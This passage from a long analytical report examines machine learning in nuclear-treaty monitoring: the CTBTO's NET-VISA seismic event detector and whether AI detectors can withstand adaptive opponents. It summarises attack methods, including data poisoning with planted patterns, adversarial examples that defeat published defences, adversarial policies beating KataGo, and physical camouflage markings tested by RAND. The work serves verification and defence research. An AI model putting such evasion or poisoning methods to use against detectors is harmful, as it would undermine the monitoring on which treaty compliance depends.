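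The program then searches for the best set of events using four kinds of move. The birth move treats each detection as a possible P wave and creates candidate events that could have produced it. A second move reassigns each detection to the candidate that explains it best. A third generates 100 random variations of each candidate and keeps the best. The variations stay within two degrees of latitude and longitude, 100 kilometres of depth, two units of magnitude and five seconds of the original. The program alternates between the second and third moves, and then a death move deletes the candidates that score too low.

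An event's score is the probability of the data if the event happened and caused the signals assigned to it, divided by the probability of the data if there was no event and those signals were false detections or trailing vibrations. The program deletes events that score below one.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the score works. Suppose four stations each record a signal within a second of the predicted time. Each station has a 0.3 chance of recording a signal in that window if the event is real, and a 0.01 chance of recording an unrelated one if it is not. Each signal therefore multiplies the odds of a real event by 30, and the four together multiply them by 810,000. If the initial odds of such an event at that place and time were 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 81.

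Two other stations that should have detected the event recorded nothing. Each had a 0.2 probability of missing a real event and would almost certainly have recorded nothing if there was no event, so each silent station divides the ratio by about five. The final score is about 3.2, and the event stays on the list. With a third silent station, the score would fall to about 0.65 and the program would delete the event.

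The IDC's database stores a score for every event and for every signal assigned to it, so analysts can see which signals most strongly support an event and which ones the program scored as doubtful. This is useful because analysts must be able to overrule the software and explain why.

### How much better it is

IDC staff compared the lists from NET-VISA and Global Association with the REB for July 2018 to July 2019, when the two programs ran in parallel on the same detections.

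| Measure | SEL3 (Global Association) | NET-VISA's list |
|---|---|---|
| REB events that the list contained | 69.75% | 86.36% |
| REB events that the list missed | 30.25% | 13.64% |
| Listed events absent from the REB | 55.90% | 52.54% |

NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many REB events as SEL3, but its list was longer, and the share of its entries that did not reach the REB was only slightly lower. In roughly the same period, it listed 116 events worldwide for every 100 on SEL3. About 61 of those 116 would be absent from the REB, compared with 56 of the 100. Analysts who started from NET-VISA's list would have about five more entries to reject or set aside for every eleven additional REB events, far fewer than the ten per additional event that the tuning allowed.

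The matching rule was loose. An automatic event matched an REB event if the two shared at least two signals, began within two minutes of each other and lay within 20 degrees (more than 2,000 kilometres) of each other. The 86.36% is therefore the share of events that NET-VISA detected, and it may have placed some of them far from where the analysts did.

Two trials before regular use give a better idea of what analysts gained. In the first, two analysts went back over three days of data that the IDC had already reviewed. NET-VISA proposed 116 events that were not in the Late Event Bulletin, and the analysts accepted 42 (36%) as real. In the second, the team took five days of data and removed the events that analysts had originally found with the scanning program. NET-VISA proposed 177 events, and the analysts accepted 75 (42%).

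These trials support the view that software should propose many possible events. People who reviewed the first three days with the older tools missed 14 real events a day, or 42 in total. But most of the additional events were too poorly recorded for the REB, the bulletin that governments rely on. Only 6 of the 42 met its standard, as did 33 of the 75 in the second trial. Eight days and two analysts are also a small basis for estimating how many events people usually miss.

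### The trouble with the yardstick

The percentages in the table are calculated as if the REB were the truth, but an event missing from the REB may be a real one that too few primary stations recorded. The figure of 52.54% therefore exaggerates how much of NET-VISA's list is wrong.

The REB also depends on the programs it is used to evaluate. Analysts start with SEL3, so they review every event on that list but have to find missing events some other way, which favours Global Association. From January 2018, however, analysts also reviewed NET-VISA's additional events after finishing SEL3, and every one they accepted for the REB counted as an event that NET-VISA had recovered. This favours NET-VISA, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

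A deeper problem is that NET-VISA learns from the same analysts whose bulletin it is tested against. If the analysts regularly attach a certain kind of stray signal to earthquakes in one region, the program will learn to do so too, and the shared mistake will count as a success in the comparison. A high score shows that the program agrees with experienced people, which is useful if the aim is to save them time, but it doesn't measure how often they both make the same mistake.

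A small number of events can be checked against an outside source. The International Seismological Centre, which collects earthquake records from around the world, publishes a list of confirmed events whose positions are known to within five kilometres. IDC staff looked for the confirmed events of 2013 in three bulletins and found more of them in NET-VISA's than in Global Association's or the analysts' own Late Event Bulletin. This is perhaps the best evidence for NET-VISA, because neither the software nor the IDC's analysts helped decide which events were real. It is weaker evidence about events in remote places, since seismologists usually need nearby stations to locate an event so precisely.

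The two programs also differ in where they find events. Between July 2018 and September 2019, NET-VISA listed 3,188 events in the eastern Mediterranean and its surroundings, and Global Association listed 1,478. One auxiliary station on Crete contributed to NET-VISA's events there 5,050 times and to Global Association's only 331 times. IDC staff thought NET-VISA was probably making better use of auxiliary stations, but they had not established the cause when they published the figures. Analysts confirmed at least some of the additional events. Replacing the program therefore changes which regions analysts attend to, as well as how many events they see.

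### Sixteen years to replace a program

The idea for NET-VISA came from a March 2009 workshop where the CTBTO asked machine-learning researchers how to improve the IDC's data processing. Analysts examined an early version's results for a 27-hour period, and the team later tested the program on all of 2013's data. It began running in parallel with Global Association in July 2017, at first using only data from the primary seismic stations. Two analysts tried it out.

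All the analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018. They review SEL3 first, then call up the events that only NET-VISA found, along with those from the scanning program. In June 2018 the IDC added data from the underwater and infrasound stations.

This arrangement was cautious because analysts could reject NET-VISA's bad proposals, losing only time, and still have Global Association's list. The IDC had good reason to be careful with Global Association, which had found every North Korean test since 2006. But the arrangement also limited NET-VISA's benefit. Analysts spent most of their effort on Global Association's weaker list, and the early requests to auxiliary stations still depended on what that program had found.

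In 2021 Saragiotis and colleagues expected NET-VISA to replace Global Association "soon". *NDC testing of the NET-VISA application integrated with SeisComP3* (2021) reports that Australia's national data centre ran a version of NET-VISA on its own computers that year and reproduced the IDC's NET-VISA list to a satisfactory extent. The test matters for trust between governments because a state that can run the software itself can check the IDC's list instead of having to trust it.

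Two evaluations followed in 2023. Ali and colleagues, who work at the IDC, compared a 1,200-day period after the introduction of NET-VISA with two earlier periods of the same length. The number of events in the Late Event Bulletin had risen by 4.6%, or about seven a day, and the number that analysts found by scanning by 17.9%. They attributed the rise to NET-VISA because SEL3 had become slightly shorter in those years. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, such as changes in how analysts worked, but the timing is consistent with their explanation. Ali and colleagues recommended swapping the two programs so that analysts would start with NET-VISA's list.

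Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, reported on tests in which NET-VISA produced the full sequence of automatic lists, as it would have to in regular service, and a human analyst judged the results. They pointed out that these lists are the first IDC products that would indicate a suspicious explosion. In the first hours, before analysts have finished, governments have only the software's proposals.

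Experts still feared that an error during NET-VISA's weekly retraining could disrupt operations, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, a poster by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues at the CTBTO's September 2025 science conference. The team therefore calculated the settings from about ten years of data, to be kept for a year or more. In a test on eight weeks of data, the share of Late Event Bulletin events that NET-VISA found rose from 77.0% to 78.0%. A combined measure of errors, which again gave a missed event about ten times the weight of a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228.

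Those gains are tiny. The main benefit is that the program stays the same from week to week, so an analyst or a government can more easily tell whether a change in the list reflects a change in the world, but the program will adjust more slowly when a station changes. The 77% and 78% are not directly comparable with the earlier 86.36%, because the Late Event Bulletin includes many small events that the REB leaves out.

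In 2025 the CTBTO's expert body considered six presentations on replacing Global Association with NET-VISA and approved the change, with the ten-year settings. Authorised users in member states will be able to see NET-VISA's list. The CTBTO reported the decision in June 2026 but gave no date for the replacement, and it has not yet announced that it has made the replacement.

The program could not go live as soon as its developers were satisfied, because 187 states had to be able to accept it, so the pace looks slow next to the rest of machine learning. The organisation now also has a financial reason to make better use of analysts' time, because in late 2025 its member states decided not to increase its budget for 2026 and 2027, even to cover inflation.

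### Deep learning is still at the edges

NET-VISA uses an older style of machine learning, in which people write down the physics and the program estimates the numbers. Deep learning uses large neural networks that learn much more of the structure themselves, usually from very many examples. It has changed earthquake research over the past decade, and the CTBTO has been testing it for several years.

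Most of the uses Saragiotis and colleagues described in 2021 were early in the pipeline. One network estimated the direction of a signal at stations with a single sensor, where the usual method is unreliable. Another was meant to correct arrival times, which took up much of the analysts' effort in 2020. A third separated signals from background noise but had to be trained for each station. The team listed event screening, the step that filters out natural events, last among future possibilities and added a question mark.

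In September 2025 the CTBTO held a conference session on machine learning. The topics of *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (CTBTO, 2025) included how to build these methods into the organization's software, which suggests they were not yet in regular use throughout the pipeline. The keynote speaker, Evgeny Burnaev of the Russian university Skoltech, described networks that would estimate the probability that an infrasound recording came from a volcano, an explosion or noise, and others that would identify radioactive isotopes (Burnaev, *ML, DL and HPC*, 2025). He also suggested turning a pipeline like NET-VISA's into a team of cooperating AI agents. These were an outside speaker's proposals, with no results from IDC operations.

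National institutes are doing some of the experiments. Steinberg (2025), in *Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations*, described work at Germany's geological institute, BGR, to train two well-known neural networks on IMS data to pick out the arrival of seismic waves. Chi (2025), in *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, invited papers for a workshop the CTBTO planned to hold in Vienna in May 2026. The topics included using AI to detect events, distinguish between types of event and spot failing instruments, as well as research on putting AI to use in regular operations.

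Better arrival times would not change the division of labour, because analysts could still check each one against the recording. A neural network that gave an event a 70% probability of being a volcano and a 20% probability of being an explosion would propose what the event was, a judgement the treaty leaves to governments. Analysts might also find it hard to examine the grounds for that proposal. A government could still treat these probabilities as one more piece of evidence, but the IDC would have to explain how its software reached them, which is much easier for NET-VISA's scores than for a large neural network's output.

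### Earthquakes don't adapt

The IDC's record is good evidence that software and analysts together find more events than either finds alone. About 30% of the events in the analyst-reviewed bulletin (REB) were missing from the automatic list (SEL3), and more than half the events on SEL3 did not reach the REB. Both figures are reasons not to send the automatic list straight to governments.

These figures are about earthquakes, however, which do not adapt when the IDC changes its software. The analysts' bulletins contain no known case of a member state trying to hide a nuclear test. The only known tests since the CTBTO was founded were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, and all three countries announced them.

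The detection of all six North Korean tests is also limited evidence that the network would catch a hidden one. Even if the six were a random sample of all the tests a state might carry out, a system that missed 39% of such tests would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. They were not a random sample, because North Korea wanted the world to know about them. A state that wanted to hide a test would choose its size, place and time to avoid detection by the network.

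NET-VISA's 86.36% is the share of ordinary events that the program finds when nobody is trying to avoid it. Deterrence depends on the detection rate for hidden tests, which could be much higher or lower. A large explosion in a quiet region, for example, might be easier to find than the average small earthquake. The analysts' review doesn't resolve this uncertainty either, because the analysts learned from the same earthquakes as the program.

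## The view that a detector which can be studied will be beaten

A government that wants to hide a weapon can read the research on detectors, watch how its rivals respond and change its plans. Sceptics conclude that a detector's results on earthquakes, or on aircraft parked in the open, give little idea of how it would perform against such a government.

Jingjie He, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, makes this argument about satellite images in *The emerging AI battlespace* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, May 2026). She describes monitoring as a game between a hider and a seeker, in which AI helps both. It helps the seeker because there are too few trained analysts for all the images, and because people overlook faint patterns or search without knowing what to look for. In one example, a company used machine learning to help identify a possible centrifuge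 assembly plant under construction in Iran. AI also helps the hider, because software can make mistakes that a person would not make with the same image.

### Four kinds of threat

Jingjie He sorts the attacks into the same four groups she had used in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, her summary for the CTBTO's 2025 science conference.

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a program learns from. The program then repeats the error in similar cases, so a verification system could repeatedly miss violations or raise false alarms. In *Hacking AI*, a guide for policymakers, Lohn (2020) notes that a planted pattern need not make sense to people, so they may not notice it.

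Model evasion alters what the program analyzes, not the program itself. It usually leads to a missed violation, though Jingjie He adds that it could in theory also create decoys that set off false alarms.

Data inference means working out what data a program was trained on. This leaks a secret even if the program keeps making correct judgements. For example, if a government trained its detector on classified images, an opponent might learn which sites its satellites had photographed.

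Model extraction means building a close copy of someone else's program. The immediate harm is again a leaked secret, but Lohn thought the greater danger was that a copy makes the other attacks easier, which may lead to a missed violation. A member of the test-ban system has less need to copy anything secretly, because it can ask the CTBTO for its methods.

Lohn wrote in 2020 that attackers and defenders were in a "cat-and-mouse game" which the defenders appeared to be losing. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST was still warning about the limits of some defences in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Both were writing about machine learning in general. Jingjie He accepts that researchers still need to investigate what camouflage designed to fool AI would mean for satellite monitoring. Her four groups are a good list of what a verification agency should worry about, but the agency cannot learn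 from them how often an attack would succeed.

### The argument in four premises

The sceptics' best argument does not depend on any particular attack. It needs four premises:

1. The monitored party has strong motives to cheat.
2. It can observe how the other side reacts.
3. It can practise in private.
4. The detector changes more slowly than the party's behaviour.

If all four premises are true, the party can keep searching until it finds a method that evades the detector, then use that method until the detector can recognize it. The detector's measured accuracy would apply mainly to methods the party had already rejected. But a real treaty could make any of the premises false.

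#### Motives

Sceptics can point to secret nuclear work in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, all of it uncovered since 1991. They can also cite a Defense One (2025) report that Chinese companies have begun to sell products meant to defeat military AI. The political climate does not encourage restraint either. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

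This view assumes that the monitored party is determined to beat the detector, which is false if the party would gain little by cheating or lose a lot if caught. Mark Daley wrote in War on the Rocks that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. Where that interest exists, the monitored party is much less determined to beat the detector. The United States and the Soviet Union apparently had such an interest when they both observed the unratified SALT II treaty.

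Most states that could try to build a nuclear bomb in secret do not seem to be trying. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce nuclear material but have not built weapons. They give each a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, or about one attempt every 20 years among the ten. They get a similar rate from the number of programmes discovered since 1991, excluding two that began before then. But nobody can count the programmes that remain hidden, and a state's motives may change long after it signs a treaty.

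#### Watching the other side react

This premise is closest to true for the test-ban system, because every member receives its event lists. It is partly true for satellite monitoring, because a government that asks another about an unexpected bomber reveals that it saw the bomber.

The premise that the hider can study the detector is false if the seeker hides its reactions. A government that says nothing may have missed a violation, or it may have seen the violation and be protecting its source, and the hider cannot easily tell which. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a program that would check whether a state was using AI for forbidden purposes without letting that state see how the program worked. A secret detector is harder to study, but it is also less useful for persuading other governments, which would have to take its owner's word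 for an accusation.

#### Practising in private

The premise is much more plausible for the software than for the violation itself, because a state can study software in an office but cannot rehearse a nuclear explosion without setting one off. The state also cannot be sure that the program it has studied is the only one in use. The Cipher Brief, an intelligence and security publication, argues that anyone hiding from satellites now has to defeat several kinds of sensor at once, which is much more complicated than defeating one.

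Practice is also less useful if the violation has to be repeated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that its proposed detector could miss most forbidden uses of AI and still be valuable, because a useful violation would probably take many uses and the discovery of even one would have serious consequences. If a method of hiding works 95% of the time and a state must use it 50 times, the chance of never being caught is about 8%, assuming the attempts are independent. Sceptics can reply that practice is meant to eliminate the 5% failure rate, and that a test-ban violation may need only one explosion.

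#### A slow detector

The CTBTO took sixteen years to approve NET-VISA, which supports this premise, and Allison and Herzog think the problem is general. Detection technology has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to wider powers for IAEA inspectors. Useful algorithms may go unused for years because of worries about sovereignty, commercial secrecy or testing. Meanwhile, companies keep improving AI and other technologies that could help a state hide a weapons programme, because they have profitable civilian uses.

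Allison and Herzog modelled mathematically how the race between detectors and hiders might develop. They start the detectors' technology at 50 points and the hiders' at 20. They cap the hiders' score at 120 because even very good AI cannot remove physical limits. The chance of discovering a secret programme depends on the gap between the two scores. The hiders' score rises smoothly, while the detectors' rises in steps. In the slowest scenario, the hiders catch up after about six years.

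The table gives the chance that at least one secret programme goes undetected within ten years, assuming states become more willing to attempt one once hiders are far ahead of detectors.

| Initial doubling time of the hiders' technology | Two modest detector upgrades | Three large upgrades, starting in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

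Allison and Herzog did not intend these figures as forecasts, and they chose several of the model's settings because they seemed plausible. One of those settings makes the chance of discovery fall steeply, from about 98% when the detectors lead by ten points to about 12% when they trail by ten, so the results depend mostly on when the hiders catch up. Real detection would probably decline more gradually. The growth rates come from technologies such as computer chips and AI models, and the ability to conceal a nuclear plant may not improve at the same pace.

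The model is more useful for showing how the premise could be false. If governments invest before a crisis, detectors can stay ahead in the slowest scenario and keep their lead for longer before losing it in the middle one. When the hiders are improving quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large.

The premise can also fail because the hider is slow. A missile field takes years to build, and a seeker can update its software several times before it is finished. Analysts can also run new software on archived recordings and images. A state that fools this year's detector may therefore still be caught by a later one, although a discovery ten years on may come too late for a response.

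Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a party can beat the detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. If the software misreads a seismic recording, the recording still exists. But the experts need a reason to look at it, and the software often provides that reason.

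### Which defences could rivals share?

Jingjie He does not conclude that seekers should give up on AI. She proposed six defences in 2025 and reduced them to five in 2026 by combining the last two, on adapting to new risks and planning for emergencies. These five would suit an organisation that can exclude its opponents. In a treaty organisation the opponents may be members, so each defence divides into a part that rivals could plausibly run together and a part that each would keep to itself.

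| Defence | What rivals could run together | What each would probably keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Control access to data and models, and check their quality | Quality checks on shared data | Its own images and detectors |
| Make the AI itself harder to mislead | Agreed minimum tests | Weaknesses it has found |
| Monitor the whole system more closely | A common record of changes and faults in shared software | Monitoring of its own satellites |
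| Share knowledge and raise awareness of threats | Training, conferences and general research | Details of particular attacks |
| Adapt to new risks and prepare for failures | A procedure for when a shared detector fails | Its own backup sources |

Access control is the hardest to share, because the test-ban treaty gives every member, including a would-be violator, the right to learn how the data centre processes its data.

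Joint work on stronger detectors has a different problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that could enforce agreements about AI, warns that a state that helps design the equipment could plant subtle weaknesses in it. A state could do the same to a jointly built detector, and rivals who tested it together would all learn where it fails.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who see this kind of difficulty as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

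Sharing general knowledge is much easier, and the CTBTO's conferences already bring together researchers from rival states. Planning for failure also looks feasible. In Daley's example of an AI agreement, the parties would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Parties to a nuclear treaty could likewise agree on what to do if a detector stops working or one of them has reason to distrust it. Updating a shared detector quickly would be harder, since each party would want to examine the changes.

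States could reasonably combine a shared detector that everyone can inspect with private ones that opponents cannot study. The test-ban system already works roughly like this, since some governments also have their own satellites. A violator would have to worry about detectors it has never seen. But a government that based an accusation on a private detector might have to either reveal the detector or be disbelieved.

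### Where the three views part

Supporters of remote monitoring, those who want analysts to decide and the sceptics all accept that detectors make mistakes. They disagree about five questions:

- Can a detector resist attack by an opponent who has studied it? Sceptics expect the opponent to win eventually, while supporters of remote monitoring think that large-scale cheating would leave too many other traces.
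- Will it recognise a violation unlike the cases it learned from? People found China's silos by learning a new visual sign, but analysts who have seen only earthquakes and announced tests may share the software's blind spots.
- Are the data complete and genuine? All three views depend on this, because neither software nor an analyst can judge an event correctly from missing or altered data.
- How much harm do false alarms do? They cost little if an analyst deletes them, and much more if one government acts on them against another.
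- How much do human review and independent checks add? Those who want analysts to decide rely on them most, and sceptics doubt that they will help if everyone depends on the same data or looks only where the software points.

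## Whether detectors withstand an opponent who adapts

Researchers have known since 2013 that adversarial examples can fool well-trained programs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) credits the discovery to two teams, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio. By 2020 researchers had written thousands of papers on attacks and defences. Most use photographs of everyday objects, and some of the most informative use a board game. Very few concern treaty monitoring, but together these papers are still the best record of what happens when one group builds a program to recognise something and another group, free to change its approach, tries to beat it.

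### Defences that failed a second test

A new defence tends to look good at first because its designers test it against existing attacks, but an opponent who has read their paper will try a different one.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. These were all the accepted defences that lacked a mathematical proof but whose designers claimed they would hold even against an attacker who knew the model completely. The team broke six completely and one partly, without giving the attacker any power that the designers had ruled out.

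The seven broken defences had the same flaw. Automated attacks usually find a harmful change to an input by following the model's gradient, which measures how its answer would shift if the input changed slightly. These defences made the gradient useless to attackers, so the standard attacks failed and the defences scored well. The model's weak spots remained, and the team found other ways to reach them. The two defences without the flaw both used adversarial training, in which a model trains on altered examples until it classifies them correctly. Adversarial training has since become the most widely studied defence.

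By 2020 researchers knew they should test a defence against attackers who adapt to it, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests, and got past all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and the team concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated because each attack has to fit the defence. A monitoring agency therefore needs skilled people to study its particular detector, and can't treat the detector's score against a standard set of attacks as a safety margin.

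Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen cases to illustrate different kinds of defence, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for defences in general. Papers on attacks can exaggerate too. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had shown only their best examples.

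Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. This asymmetry supports the sceptics and applies to any detector, but it doesn't establish how much effort an attack takes or how often it works.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of cases that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change the rules permit. For a model f and a set of images, each with pixel values x and a correct label y, it is the share of images for which

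f(x + δ) = y for every change δ that alters no pixel by more than ε.

Ordinary accuracy is robust accuracy with ε set to zero, so robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 94 of 100 images correctly, but for 20 of those 94, some permitted change would make it err. Its ordinary accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 74%.

Testers can't try every possible change to an image, so they run strong attacks and count the images the model still gets right. The published figure is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same four attacks on every model and also records the results of tailored attacks that lowered the score further. One model scored 75.28% against the four standard attacks, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% against a tailored attack. Another fell from 71.28% to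 64.20%.

The table gives scores from RobustBench and from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended models with undefended ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The permitted change is about 3% of the brightness range for the CIFAR collections and half that for ImageNet.

| Images | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
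|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top of the leaderboard, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Most robust model | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | Most robust model | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Six years of work on CIFAR-10, the easiest set of pictures, raised robust accuracy from 44% to 74%, but the best defended model still fails on about a quarter of them when someone makes changes that people would hardly notice. The scores in the last two rows may be too high, because they come from the standard attacks alone and both models use the method that lost two points to a tailored attack on CIFAR-10.

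Making models robust to attack also makes them less accurate when nobody is attacking. The most robust ImageNet model misclassifies about 21% of ordinary photographs, compared with 9% for the best undefended model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but Bunzel found that defended ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same design. A monitoring agency using a defended detector would make extra mistakes about innocent events every day, and would benefit from the defense only if someone tried to deceive the detector.

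An ordinary accuracy test does not show how robust a model is to attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes scores for 17 defended models on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One classified 75.3% correctly without an attack and 38.8% under attack, while another scored 75.0% and 53.6%. An agency that compared the two only on ordinary images would think them about equally good.

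These recent tests cover older models. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024. Either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models, and the leaderboard can't show which.

For some models, researchers can prove a minimum accuracy under attack instead of only measuring a maximum. One RobustBench entry from 2020 has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, which no future attack can reduce if it stays within the benchmark's limits on changing the pictures. The guarantee comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy, since the same model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

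All these scores measure accuracy against an attacker who edits the image itself. A state watched by another country's satellites normally cannot do that without breaking into that country's computers. It can change what is on the ground, which may alter a pixel's brightness by far more than 3% but gives it much less control over what the camera records. Robust accuracy, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well a satellite detector would work against a state that disguises or moves its weapons.

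### Go programs that kept losing

In the board game Go, an attacker can change the opposing program's input only by making legal moves, much as a monitored party can only change its own behaviour. Go should favour the defender, because the best programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program could see how KataGo's neural network responded to any position, but had no access to the network's parameters. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was playing well above the level of the best humans.

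The attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It wins by drawing KataGo into one particular blunder, which lets it capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer, and the method also worked on other leading programs. Searching more positions helped KataGo only partly. It still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions before each move.

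Wang and colleagues discovered the ring attack by making their attacker adapt. Their first attacker had tricked KataGo into ending games too early. They added a rule that prevented this and trained a new attacker against the protected version. It learned the ring attack, which was entirely different and much harder to stop.

KataGo's developer began training the program on ring positions in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, using 8% of the computing spent on the defence, and the attacker's win rate rose from zero to as much as 92%.

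In February 2024 the developer added examples of the newer attacks to KataGo's training. The team trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May version. The team also found a new weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The attacker that used it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

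To test the second defence, the team had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it, even when the defender searched very deeply. A separate attacker that had never played the earlier defenders won 81% of games when the defender searched less deeply. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender.

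The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the old design caused the weakness. The new program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games against a ring attack.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
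| Retrained, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers, gives the December 2023 figures. The defences made attacks harder but not impossible, and "beaten" can mean anything from 4% to 97%. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

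Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. However, the program had to learn each variation of the ring attack separately, even though a human player would barely notice the differences and could handle the new versions just as easily as the old ones.

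KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, wrote that several of the supposedly different attacks were still ring attacks and doubted that it mattered much which variant was used. This is a fair objection to counting each variant as a new weakness. It is also discouraging, because it means that well over a year of retraining had failed to fix one known weakness.

How far the Go results apply to treaty monitoring depends on whether the sceptics' four premises hold there. The Go researchers designed their experiments so that three of them did. Their attackers saw every reaction, practised in private as often as they liked, and usually faced a defender that didn't change while they learned. The studies are strong evidence that a very capable program can lose under those conditions, but they don't show that a state could create them, particularly for something it can attempt only once.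 Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that changes while the attacker is still learning, but they did not test one.

If a monitored party could evade a detector as often as these attackers beat KataGo, a 42% success rate would leave a 58% chance of being caught, enough to deter cheating under both the light and the heavy penalty in the earlier example. A 78% success rate would leave a 22% chance, which would barely deter cheating under the heavy penalty and would not deter it under the light one. This comparison is only an illustration, because winning at Go is not the same as escaping detection.

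### Altered objects seen from the air

RAND's study comes closer to satellite monitoring. The team included Andrew Lohn, who in 2020 had thought that defenders were losing the contest. Zhang and colleagues imagined US forces using AI to search for a valuable enemy asset, and an enemy who wanted the software to miss it. They assumed that the enemy could not get into American computers and would have to alter the asset or its surroundings.

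Researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. Some of the footage included markings designed to mislead detection software. The researchers then tested whether three detection models, each trained on a different collection of aerial or satellite images, could detect the Jeep. They had designed the markings with complete knowledge of the models, so the test favored the hypothetical attacker.

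In simulation, the markings reduced all three models' detection scores to nearly zero. Outdoors, they were much less reliable. At low altitude, they sometimes caused detection errors, and in one case the software identified the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, they stopped working because the camera could no longer capture them clearly.

Imaging satellites fly hundreds of kilometres up. Zhang and colleagues concluded that markings visible from that distance would be far too big for a vehicle, so the method could suit only stationary objects. This is less reassuring for arms control than for a battlefield, because many of the things treaties limit, including missile silos and warhead stores, do not move. But any analyst who looked at the picture would probably notice such a large marking, as analysts noticed the domes over China's silos.

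The team also calculated that if markings fooled the software in 99% of video frames, and the errors were independent, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still spot the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That independence is doubtful, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and whatever fools the software in one will often fool it in the next.

The experiment used only one vehicle, one property and three models, none of which had a category for Jeeps. Two of the models were trained on satellite pictures of towns, and one of these often labelled even the unmarked Jeep a building. Zhang and colleagues gave no detection rates for the outdoor trial, and they warned that their figures illustrate the problem but do not settle it. The study is good evidence that success in simulation may not carry over to the field, but it cannot show how often an attack on a satellite detector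 would work.

A second test, run entirely on a computer, used radar images of vehicles. One kind of alteration to the vehicles reduced the detector's combined score for finding and identifying them from 57 to 32 out of 100, but it also made their location more conspicuous. Retraining the detector on altered examples brought the score back to 56, which matches the lesson from Go that a known, fixed attack is easy to defend against. Zhang and colleagues did not try a second attack on the retrained detector, and the Go defences failed at that step.

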